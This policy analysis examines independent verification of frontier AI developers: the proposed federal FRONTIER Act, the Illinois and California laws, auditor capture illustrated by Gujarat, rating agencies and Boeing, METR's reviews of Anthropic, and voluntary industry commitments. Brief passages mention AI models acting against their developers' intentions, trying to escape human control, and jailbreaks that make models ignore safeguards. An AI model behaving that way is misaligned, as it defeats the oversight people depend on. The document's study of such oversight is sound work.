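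As a hypothetical example of how the test could work, suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and might cause only one kind of catastrophe, which would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of the catastrophe is below 10%. At 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion, a tenth of the benefits.

There is a good case for weighing benefits against risks, because a rule that tolerated no catastrophic risk would probably keep every highly capable model off the market, including models that help to cure diseases or defend computer networks. Separate limits for each danger, such as the maximum of 5 successful attacks in 1,000 in the example of North and South, are easier to enforce than a general test, but unlike a general test they miss any danger that officials did not think to list.

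But this version of the test allows more risk as a model becomes more valuable. If the benefits were $500 billion, the model in the example could pass with a 49% chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. The people harmed may also not be the ones who benefit, and the definition gives their losses no extra weight.

The standard also does not require precautions that are plainly worth their cost. Suppose another two months of testing would cost developer A $50 million and cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%. The testing would reduce expected losses by $5 billion, a hundred times its cost, but A's model has already passed without it. A and B are most tempted to skip such precautions. A stricter standard would require any further precaution that reduces expected harm by more than it costs.

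The result also depends on numbers that nobody can measure well. If one IVO put the risk at 1% and another at 15%, the first would pass the model and the second would fail it, though both might be using respectable methods. The bill lets each IVO propose its own methods, so A and B could face different limits under the same statute. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, which could narrow the difference. Those rules would also have to set a baseline for measuring benefits, because the definition does not include one. If B already sells an equally useful model, A's release adds much less than its total benefits suggest.

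### Getting and losing a licence

To become an IVO, an organisation would send the Under Secretary a plan setting out the tests, metrics and methods it would use, how it would prescribe fixes and check them, and how its methods would keep up with the technology. The plan would also give the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could license the organisation only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the standard. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on these decisions.

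This is close to the licensing stage of a regulatory market, except that the IVO assesses, recommends and reports but cannot stop a release or fine its client.

The Under Secretary's rules must require an IVO's licence to be revoked if its plan is materially misleading, it departs from the plan in a way that impairs its work, it loses its independence, its methods become obsolete, or it fails in its statutory duties. An IVO also loses its licence if models it has verified fall short of the standard. It has a defence if it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix, and the model fell short because the developer didn't make the fix.

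That defence gives IVOs a reason to investigate thoroughly, much like the "vigilant incentive" that Bova and colleagues modelled. Both have the same weakness, which is that government must discover what the verifier missed. The bill helps a little by letting the Under Secretary order a new assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings.

Revocation matters more because the bill protects IVOs from lawsuits, which leaves a careless IVO with little to lose except its licence. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims arising from a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Victims therefore could not sue an IVO for carelessness, or for property damage even if it had been dishonest. Without this immunity, few organisations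 might take on the work, since one judgment could bankrupt them.

A shortage of IVOs would weaken even that threat. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry. These reports would reveal any shortage, but they would not increase the supply of IVOs.

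A developer's duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on clients, or 90 days after the developer enters the top tier, whichever is later. The Under Secretary must write the licensing rules within 180 days of enactment but has no deadline for granting the first licence, and if no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin. If the rules took the full 180 days and a licence followed at once, the duty would begin about a year and a half after enactment.

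### From the verifier's report to the developer's response

Once hired, an IVO could ask for unredacted documents and records, and for access to staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow security rules to protect its secrets, and the IVO must describe in its report any material limit on what it could see. The IVO's work covers models the developer uses internally as well as those it sells, so it would see early work that rivals cannot observe.

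The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least once every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften the findings before government reads them. If new information shows that an earlier finding no longer holds, or that the recommended fixes would no longer be enough, the IVO has seven days to send a supplemental report. The same applies if something the developer told government has become inaccurate.

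| Step | After a regular report | After a supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do** | Within 14 days | Within 7 days |
| **IVO gives its opinion on whether that is adequate** | Within 7 more days | Within 7 more days |
| **Developer sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary** | Within 30 days of the report | Within 21 days of the report |
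| **Developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy** | Within 30 days of the report | No such duty |

If A received a regular report on 1 March, it would have to answer the IVO by 15 March. The IVO would have to give its opinion by 22 March at the latest, and the Under Secretary would have both by 31 March.

None of these steps has to come before a release. Developer A could release a new model in the middle of a reporting period without its IVO's approval, as long as it published its own report on the model by the day of release. An IVO that was watching closely might object within days, but by then A would already have won the customers it wanted from an early release. The Under Secretary could order an assessment sooner, but the bill does not make one automatic.

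### When danger is imminent

If an IVO determines that a model fails the standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, a faster procedure requires it to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, even without a referral. This power covers frontier developers in every tier.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, first giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless there is no time. The developer would have 10 days after the order to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. If the developer requested a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary decided on day 40, the Secretary would have only five days left to issue a final order.

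A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, but doing so does not suspend the order. Before a final order exists, courts can hear only constitutional claims.

The power may be broader than its name suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Read literally, this could include any model that carries a material risk of catastrophe today, even if the catastrophe itself is far off. The definition also doesn't account for benefits, so a model could pass the IVO's test and still be open to suspension. Developers would have reason to want a narrower definition, but the bill would also make this procedure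 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

### What a breach would cost

A very large developer that fails to hire an IVO, denies it access or misses a reporting step faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a year-long breach would cost up to $365 million.

To reach the top tier, a developer needs revenue above $5 billion over three years, an average of about $1.67 billion a year. $365 million is about 22% of a year's revenue for a company just above that line, but about 0.7% for a market leader that earned, say, $50 billion a year.

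If the market leader shut out its IVO for 60 days to release a model without scrutiny, it would be fined at most $60 million. Its revenue over those 60 days is about $8.2 billion, so even if detection were certain, the company would still gain if the breach raised its profit, before the fine, by more than 0.7% of that revenue. The fine is a serious deterrent for the smallest companies in the tier but a minor expense for the largest. A penalty set as a share of revenue would avoid this problem.

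Court orders would deter the largest developers more. The US Attorney General and the attorneys general of states that chose to take part could seek an injunction as well as a fine. Breaking an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion over a year, and anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

Failing the standard itself is not on the list of breaches that lead to a fine. Suppose A's IVO reports that A's safeguards are inadequate. A replies on time that it intends to make some changes, and the IVO issues an opinion that these are not enough. A sends that opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted copy of the report. A has met every deadline, and the bill sets no penalty for its inadequate safeguards.

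The government could still fine A for breaking its own published framework, or for adopting one that fell below the minimum requirements. It could also suspend the model if the risk was imminent. The Under Secretary must also write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and these could fill the gap if they came with a penalty that survived a court challenge. As the bill stands, however, the cost-benefit test determines what an IVO must report more than what a developer must do.

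### Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), making Illinois the first state to require frontier developers to pay for independent audits. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor every year. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

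Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer decides which firms qualify as auditors, and the state does not license them. Auditors must have technical expertise in frontier safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards. The engrossed text, which predates the final version, forbids the auditor and the developer to hold a financial interest in each other and bars payments that depend on the audit's result.

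An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the Act and followed its own framework, not whether that framework is strict enough. If developer A promises two months of testing for biological weapons risks and developer B promises only to "assess" them, A can fail its audit after seven weeks of testing while B passes after one week. The law makes it harder for developers to break a promise secretly, but it also gives them an incentive to promise less.

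The penalties are small. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and these amounts don't increase for each day a violation continues. If each missed audit counts as one violation, a developer that skipped two in a row would owe at most $4 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first fine would be 0.2% of that revenue.

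Even so, audit requirements have been hard to enact. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement in its RAISE Act, but negotiators later removed it under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, that the House passed it unanimously and that only five senators opposed it. The companies' support is consistent with the idea that leading developers would accept a standard that also binds their rivals, but it is weak evidence that they would accept a demanding one, because the Illinois law lets each developer write its own framework.

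### California designates verifiers but does not require anyone to use them

California's SB 813 began much closer to the voluntary scheme that Ball proposed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a March 2025 version in which the state attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model caused harm, its developer would have had immunity from civil suits. By January 2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission on AI standards, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. Fathom is a non-profit, funded by philanthropists and not corporations, that promotes independent verification across the country and also supports the FRONTIER Act. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, another 2026 version had the commission publish both minimum and more advanced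 standards.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text does not include immunity, a commission or two levels of standards. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how AI auditors can apply to become IVOs, what qualifies them and when they should lose the designation. Applicants must show their expertise and submit their methods. IVOs may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

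Developers do not have to hire an IVO, and those that do gain only a modest advantage in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could offer the audit as evidence that it had been careful, but the injured person could still win.

Developers have much less incentive to join if an audit gives them only useful evidence instead of complete immunity. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $20 million a year and verification would cost $3 million. Complete immunity would be well worth the price. If the audit served only as evidence and cut the expected cost of lawsuits by a tenth, it would save $2 million, and a developer that considered only money would not pay for it. The weaker reward does benefit the public, because people harmed by a certified model keep their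 right to sue. Customers, insurers or a later statute could give developers a stronger reason to hire an IVO.

The law may also help competitors agree on what good testing is. The agency must set up working groups on standards that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A and B could discuss test methods there at the state's invitation, but they would not have to adopt the groups' recommendations.

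On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, which regulates auditors regardless of who hires them. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering with the same agency. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a system needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company they are auditing, or audit a company if they have an interest that would impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Registration means that an auditor has accepted these rules, whereas designation under SB 813 is meant to show that it assesses AI risks well.

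Three other states have taken smaller steps. Connecticut has a pilot, Virginia ordered a study with a report due on 1 November 2026, and Minnesota has a bill.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Who is covered | Compulsory? | Who licenses the checker | Standard | Reward or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act, licensed IVOs** (bill) | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Yes | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million a day for breaching the duties to hire, give access and report |
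| **FRONTIER Act, annual audits** (bill) | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Yes | Nobody | The developer's own framework, subject to federal minimum requirements | Up to $1 million a day |
| **Illinois SB 315** (law) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Yes, from 2028 | Nobody | The Act and the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
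| **California SB 813** (law) | AI auditors that want to become IVOs | No | Government Operations Agency designates them | Criteria due by 2028 | An audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit |
| **California AB 1405** (law) | AI auditors that conduct covered audits | Yes for auditors, from 2029 | Government Operations Agency registers them | Rules on independence and conduct | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |

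Only the top tier of the FRONTIER Act combines a licensed verifier, a duty to hire it and a standard that the developer did not write. That tier and the bill's audit rule are the only measures in the table that are not yet law.

### Whether federal law should displace the states

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the Illinois law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as targets. The last two require developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, set terms for their own purchases, and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers. Ordinary negligence suits should therefore survive,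 and the bill gives developers no safe harbour from them.

A state could argue that obligations it enacted before the federal law are not "new." The sponsors' summary suggests otherwise, but a court would give more weight to the text.

Supporters of preemption want a single national rule. Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork. For example, California allows 15 days to report a serious incident, while Illinois and New York allow 72 hours. A national rule would also bind developers that avoid doing business in the strictest states.

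So far, however, the three state laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The engrossed text of Illinois's bill also lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state has designated as substantially equivalent or stricter, including on audits. That would remove most of the duplicated work while still letting Illinois require more.

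State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, described Washington as "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that Newsom called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed the bill. A national law is compatible with both views if it sets a minimum that states may exceed. The FRONTIER Act would instead set a maximum on the subjects it covers.

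Preemption would also leave some developers with less oversight than they have under state law. A company with revenue of $600 million last year and AI spending of $800 million over three years would have to hire an auditor under the Illinois rule but would fall short of the federal spending threshold. Once federal law displaced the Illinois rule, no law would require an audit. The federal tiers would also cover some developers that state law does not, such as a start-up that had spent $1 billion and earned only $60 million.

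Timing is a more serious problem. Preemption would take effect on enactment because the bill sets no delay for it, while the federal duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor would begin a year later. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027 and courts accepted the sponsors' reading, California could no longer enforce its framework requirement from that day, and no federal requirement would replace it until July 2028. The duty to hire an IVO would start even later. Congress could close this gap by letting each state rule stand until the matching federal duty was in force.

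## Who chooses and pays the verifier

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an IVO, but each could choose its own. Developers in Illinois also choose their own auditors, as do those that volunteer for verification in California. A company that chooses its verifier, pays it and can replace it the next year has some influence over the result, even if both mean to be honest.

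Suppose developer A pays a verifier $3 million a year. The verifier discovers and reports that A's engineers cut the biological weapons test from two months to five weeks. When the contract ends, A looks for a verifier that would have accepted the shorter test. The other verifiers can guess why their competitor lost the work. They can win clients by being more lenient without falsifying anything, because whether five weeks of testing was adequate is a matter of judgment.

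Standards can slip even if no verifier changes its behaviour. Suppose half of all developers start with a strict verifier, 30% of those with a strict verifier switch each year, and those who switch are equally likely to pick a strict or a lenient replacement. If lenient verifiers never lose a client, the share of developers with a strict one falls from 50% to 22% in five years. A ban on fees that depend on the result, such as California's, protects the verifier's fee for the current year, but the developer can still hire a different verifier the next year.

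The Institute for Law and AI made this objection in August 2026 in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay first published by AI Frontiers. Supporters of IVOs expect competition to keep verifiers' methods good and up to date, but the essay argues that verifiers have a financial reason to be lenient because they compete for business from the companies they certify. It favours compulsory insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money.

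### Whether a licence or a reputation keeps verifiers strict

Defenders of licensed verifiers reply that a lenient verifier could lose its licence, and with it all its clients. This threat is a stronger deterrent for verifiers with more clients. Suppose a verifier has n clients of equal value, a strict report loses it the client with probability r, and a lenient report loses it the licence with probability q. On average, it loses r clients by being strict and q × n by being lenient, so strictness is in its interest when q is at least r/n. If a strict report drives the client away half the time, a verifier with 100 clients will be strict as long as government catches at least one lenient report in 200, but for a verifier with two clients government must catch at least one in four. Frontier AI has so few developers that its verifiers would be closer to the two-client case.

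The other reply is that verifiers have a reputation to protect, because a certificate from a verifier known to be lenient convinces nobody. That is true when the client wants the certificate to persuade somebody, such as a wary customer or insurer. It is less true when the law demands a certificate, because one from any licensed verifier meets the requirement. A verifier's reputation also suffers only once its mistakes come to light, which could take decades for catastrophic risks.

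### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these incentives comes from the western Indian state of Gujarat, which required plants with high pollution potential to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed those terms for some plants but not others.

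The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and selected 233 of them at random for the new terms. For two years, the regulator randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants. The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover a proper audit. Other engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings proved accurate. The remaining 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors.

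Under the old terms, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the main air pollutant, when 59% actually did. Reported readings bunched just below the limit. Under the new terms, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked for both groups of plants at once reported more truthfully only where the new terms applied. So the improvement came from the terms of the job rather than from honest auditors driving out dishonest ones.

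The treated plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, a modest change compared with the spread between plants. The cuts came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from the regulator once it knew their true emissions.

Random selection makes this unusually strong evidence that who chooses and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports, and that the audited company responds. But Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from randomly assigning auditors, from the pooled fee or from the repeat checks.

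Auditing a frontier developer also differs from auditing a plant in Gujarat. A second engineer can measure the same chimney a few weeks later and compare the reading with a numerical limit. A verifier can similarly recheck how often attackers get dangerous help from a model, but no repeat visit would show that an opinion on whether the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk was false. Gujarat also had many auditors who could do the job, so it mattered little which one a plant was assigned. Better reports reduced pollution only because the regulator was prepared to act on them, whereas the FRONTIER Act as drafted has no fine for failing the standard itself.

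### Rating agencies, Arthur Andersen and Boeing

Credit rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging the companies whose debt they rated. For mortgage securities, a handful of investment banks brought in much of the business. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies, hear what rating each was likely to give, and pay only for the one it used. Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. According to the federal commission that investigated the financial crisis, 83% of those given that rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The arrangement failed because clients could learn the likely rating before paying for it. Developer A could likewise ask three IVOs for a trial assessment and hire whichever gave the most favorable one.

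Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. Andersen's customer was Enron's management, whose accounts it was checking. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for work other than the audit. The $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so Andersen had more to lose from losing its licence than from losing Enron as a client, and should have been strict. But the partners who handled Enron's account owed much of their own standing to it. When one of Andersen's accounting experts objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained, and Andersen took him off the account. A verifier's independence therefore depends on the incentives of the people doing the work, not only the firm's.

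The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 dealt with several of these faults. Auditors of listed companies may no longer sell most consulting services to the companies they audit. A committee of independent directors, not the managers, hires the auditor and sets its fee, and the partner in charge must hand over the audit after five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and is funded by a levy on listed companies and brokers. However, companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2023 the board's inspectors still found that about 46% of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. That figure overstates the failure rate for audits in general, because the inspectors select many audits that look risky.

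Boeing's own employees checked its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The company had designed software for the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Two crashes involving the software later killed 346 people. Investigators for the House of Representatives found that at least four of the employees who worked for the FAA in this way knew about the test, and found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of these employees had reported signs of undue pressure. A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the people Boeing appoints and forbids managers to interfere with them. Independent verifiers would avoid the worst of this pressure, since the developer would not employ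 them. But Boeing also controlled what information reached the FAA, and a developer can do the same to an outside verifier.

### What METR could establish at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much a developer can control even when it does not pay its assessor. METR, a non-profit funded by donations, took no payment from Anthropic for its latest assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But Anthropic decided what METR could see and how much of it METR could publish.

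On 20 October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developer's intentions. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, but did neither, although the review was unflattering. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In May, METR (2026) had likewise found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

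A company can consent to criticism, and Anthropic has done so more than once, which is evidence of good faith. But this doesn't show what would happen to a review that put a major release at risk, because a veto is easy to keep in reserve and the public might never learn that the company had used it.

Anthropic later announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team much closer access, similar to that of its own employees. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Anthropic could still turn down individual requests, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to test unreleased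 models itself.

The resulting study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

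Such access can reveal a gap between what a company knows and what it publishes. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Brinsa writes, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which nobody could have concluded from the public report alone.

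METR could not let anyone else check its work. Its main published calculation puts recent progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR preferred a figure of about two partly because of evidence that readers can't see, and it acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. That right matters because readers who know that evidence is missing can discount the conclusion. When METR assessed four developers earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it could state that, apart from the exceptions it noted, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions.

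Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know their rivals' strength often take more risks. Details of how Anthropic got faster would also help B catch up. These are reasons to keep the evidence from B and the public, but not from a government official who is bound to secrecy.

Critics doubt that better access would be enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to the industry, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. METR discloses those ties, and an undated post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says METR did not mean to claim that it was auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight. The criticism describes METR's powers fairly, but the published reviews suggest that it underestimates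 what an assessor without power can find out.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so a verifier must offer an opinion. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concludes that companies should make the evidence public so that other researchers can develop such methods. If Cotra is right, even a fully independent verifier could be wrong, and secrecy would make the mistake harder to find.

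Access also depends on each company's goodwill. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the agreements gave less than the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. Under voluntary terms, A can give assessors broad access while B gives them very little, and both can truthfully announce that they have outside assessors.

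### Remedies, and which of them the AI measures adopt

The FRONTIER Act is strongest on the problem of consent to access. An IVO could demand unredacted records, and it would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. Redactions would apply only to the public copy. METR had neither power at Anthropic.

The bill does much less about who chooses and pays the verifier, the two things that changed in Gujarat. If the regulator assigned verifiers, a developer couldn't pick a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. None of the federal or state measures does this. In 2010 the Senate voted for a similar system, in which a board would assign agencies to rate complex securities. But the final Dodd-Frank Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the proposal first, and the commission never set up such a system.

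Assignment has a drawback, which is greatest in a regulatory market. Hadfield and Clark rely on developers' freedom to choose their regulator, because it rewards private regulators for finding cheaper or quicker methods. If government assigned regulators by lot, South would gain no clients by meeting North's ceiling at a third of the price. A legislature could avoid this by letting developers choose the regulator that sets their requirements and having government assign the testers who check the result.

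Pooled fees complement the assignment of verifiers but do little without it. If each developer still picked its own verifier, the pool would pay whichever one the developer chose. None of the AI measures pools verifiers' fees, and California's law expressly lets IVOs charge their clients market rates.

Rotation is a weaker remedy. A verifier that must leave after a fixed term has no long contract to protect, although it may still want to please other developers. The European Union generally makes listed companies change their audit firm after ten years, while Sarbanes-Oxley requires only the audit partners to rotate. In frontier AI, each new verifier would need months to learn how a developer's systems work, and with three verifiers in the market, A would soon return to its first one. The Under Secretary and California's agency could still require rotation in the rules they would write on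 verifiers' independence.

Repeat checks catch incompetence as well as bias. In Gujarat, auditors knew that some of their readings would be measured again, but not which ones. The FRONTIER Act partly adopts this remedy by letting the Under Secretary order a new assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. But an official who has to decide each time whether to order a check may seldom do so, especially if it would annoy a powerful company. A rule requiring government testers to repeat a random fifth of all assessments would be harder to neglect.

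Investors can sue an auditor that knowingly approved a listed company's false accounts, but the bill would make an IVO immune from nearly all claims over a catastrophe. That makes the choice of verifier more important, since A's preferred IVO could be lenient with little risk of being sued by the people it endangered.

Congress could have IVOs assigned to developers and paid from a pool without adding much administration. The Under Secretary would already register developers and license IVOs, and could also collect a fee from each developer and assign the work. For the first few years, there might be only two or three IVOs. Assigning them by draw would then mainly stop a developer from dismissing its current IVO, which would still matter because dismissal is when a strict verifier has the most to lose.

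## Voluntary agreements among AI developers

Licensed verifiers cannot bind anyone until a legislature acts, but developers have already made promises to the public and to each other. Under this private ordering, developer A might promise to test every model for two months before release, and developer B might promise the same to avoid looking careless. Employees, researchers and journalists then watch what both companies do. If A is caught cutting a test short, it loses the trust of customers and recruits, or loses access to something that other developers share only with companies that keep their promises.

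No one fines a developer for breaking a voluntary commitment, so its incentive to comply depends on whether outsiders would notice a breach and how much the embarrassment or lost access would harm it.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to look for flaws in their own models by attacking them, to report publicly on what the models could do, and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

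In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had made the commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two scorers worked separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

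The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The average score for the security of model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero may mean only that a company did not disclose what it does, which is sometimes sensible for security reasons. A full score can also mean little. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they made no audio or image models to watermark. All 16 got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had all joined the same government consortium, but only seven showed that a forum they belonged to disclosed anything about risks. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps promote the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government.

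Companies that signed in the first round scored 69% on average, while those that signed in the second scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores reflect how companies were already inclined to behave more than what the promises changed. The White House also set up no way to monitor the promises, and some, such as "empowering trust and safety teams", were too vague for anyone to prove that a company had broken them.

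The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Each company promised that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a framework stating the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

The deadline made it easy to see which companies had failed to publish a framework. About a dozen had published one by the spring of 2025, fewer than had signed, and signatories without one faced no penalty. The promise to stop was much harder to check, because each company chose its own limits and only its own staff knew how close a model had come to them. After the Paris summit, Anthropic welcomed the commitments but said governments needed to enforce the transparency of the companies' plans. State laws in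 California, New York and Illinois now do so, but none defines how much risk is too much.

### Sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum's executive director named the same six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI is not a member.

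In the study by Wang and colleagues, Forum members scored 74% on average, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The Forum may have helped, because it publishes technical advice on carrying out such commitments. But its members are also among the largest developers, with the most staff to write public documents, so the gap is only weak evidence that joining an association makes a company safer.

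In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information, which *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as voluntary. The agreement covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards); attempts to break into models or tamper with them; and "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

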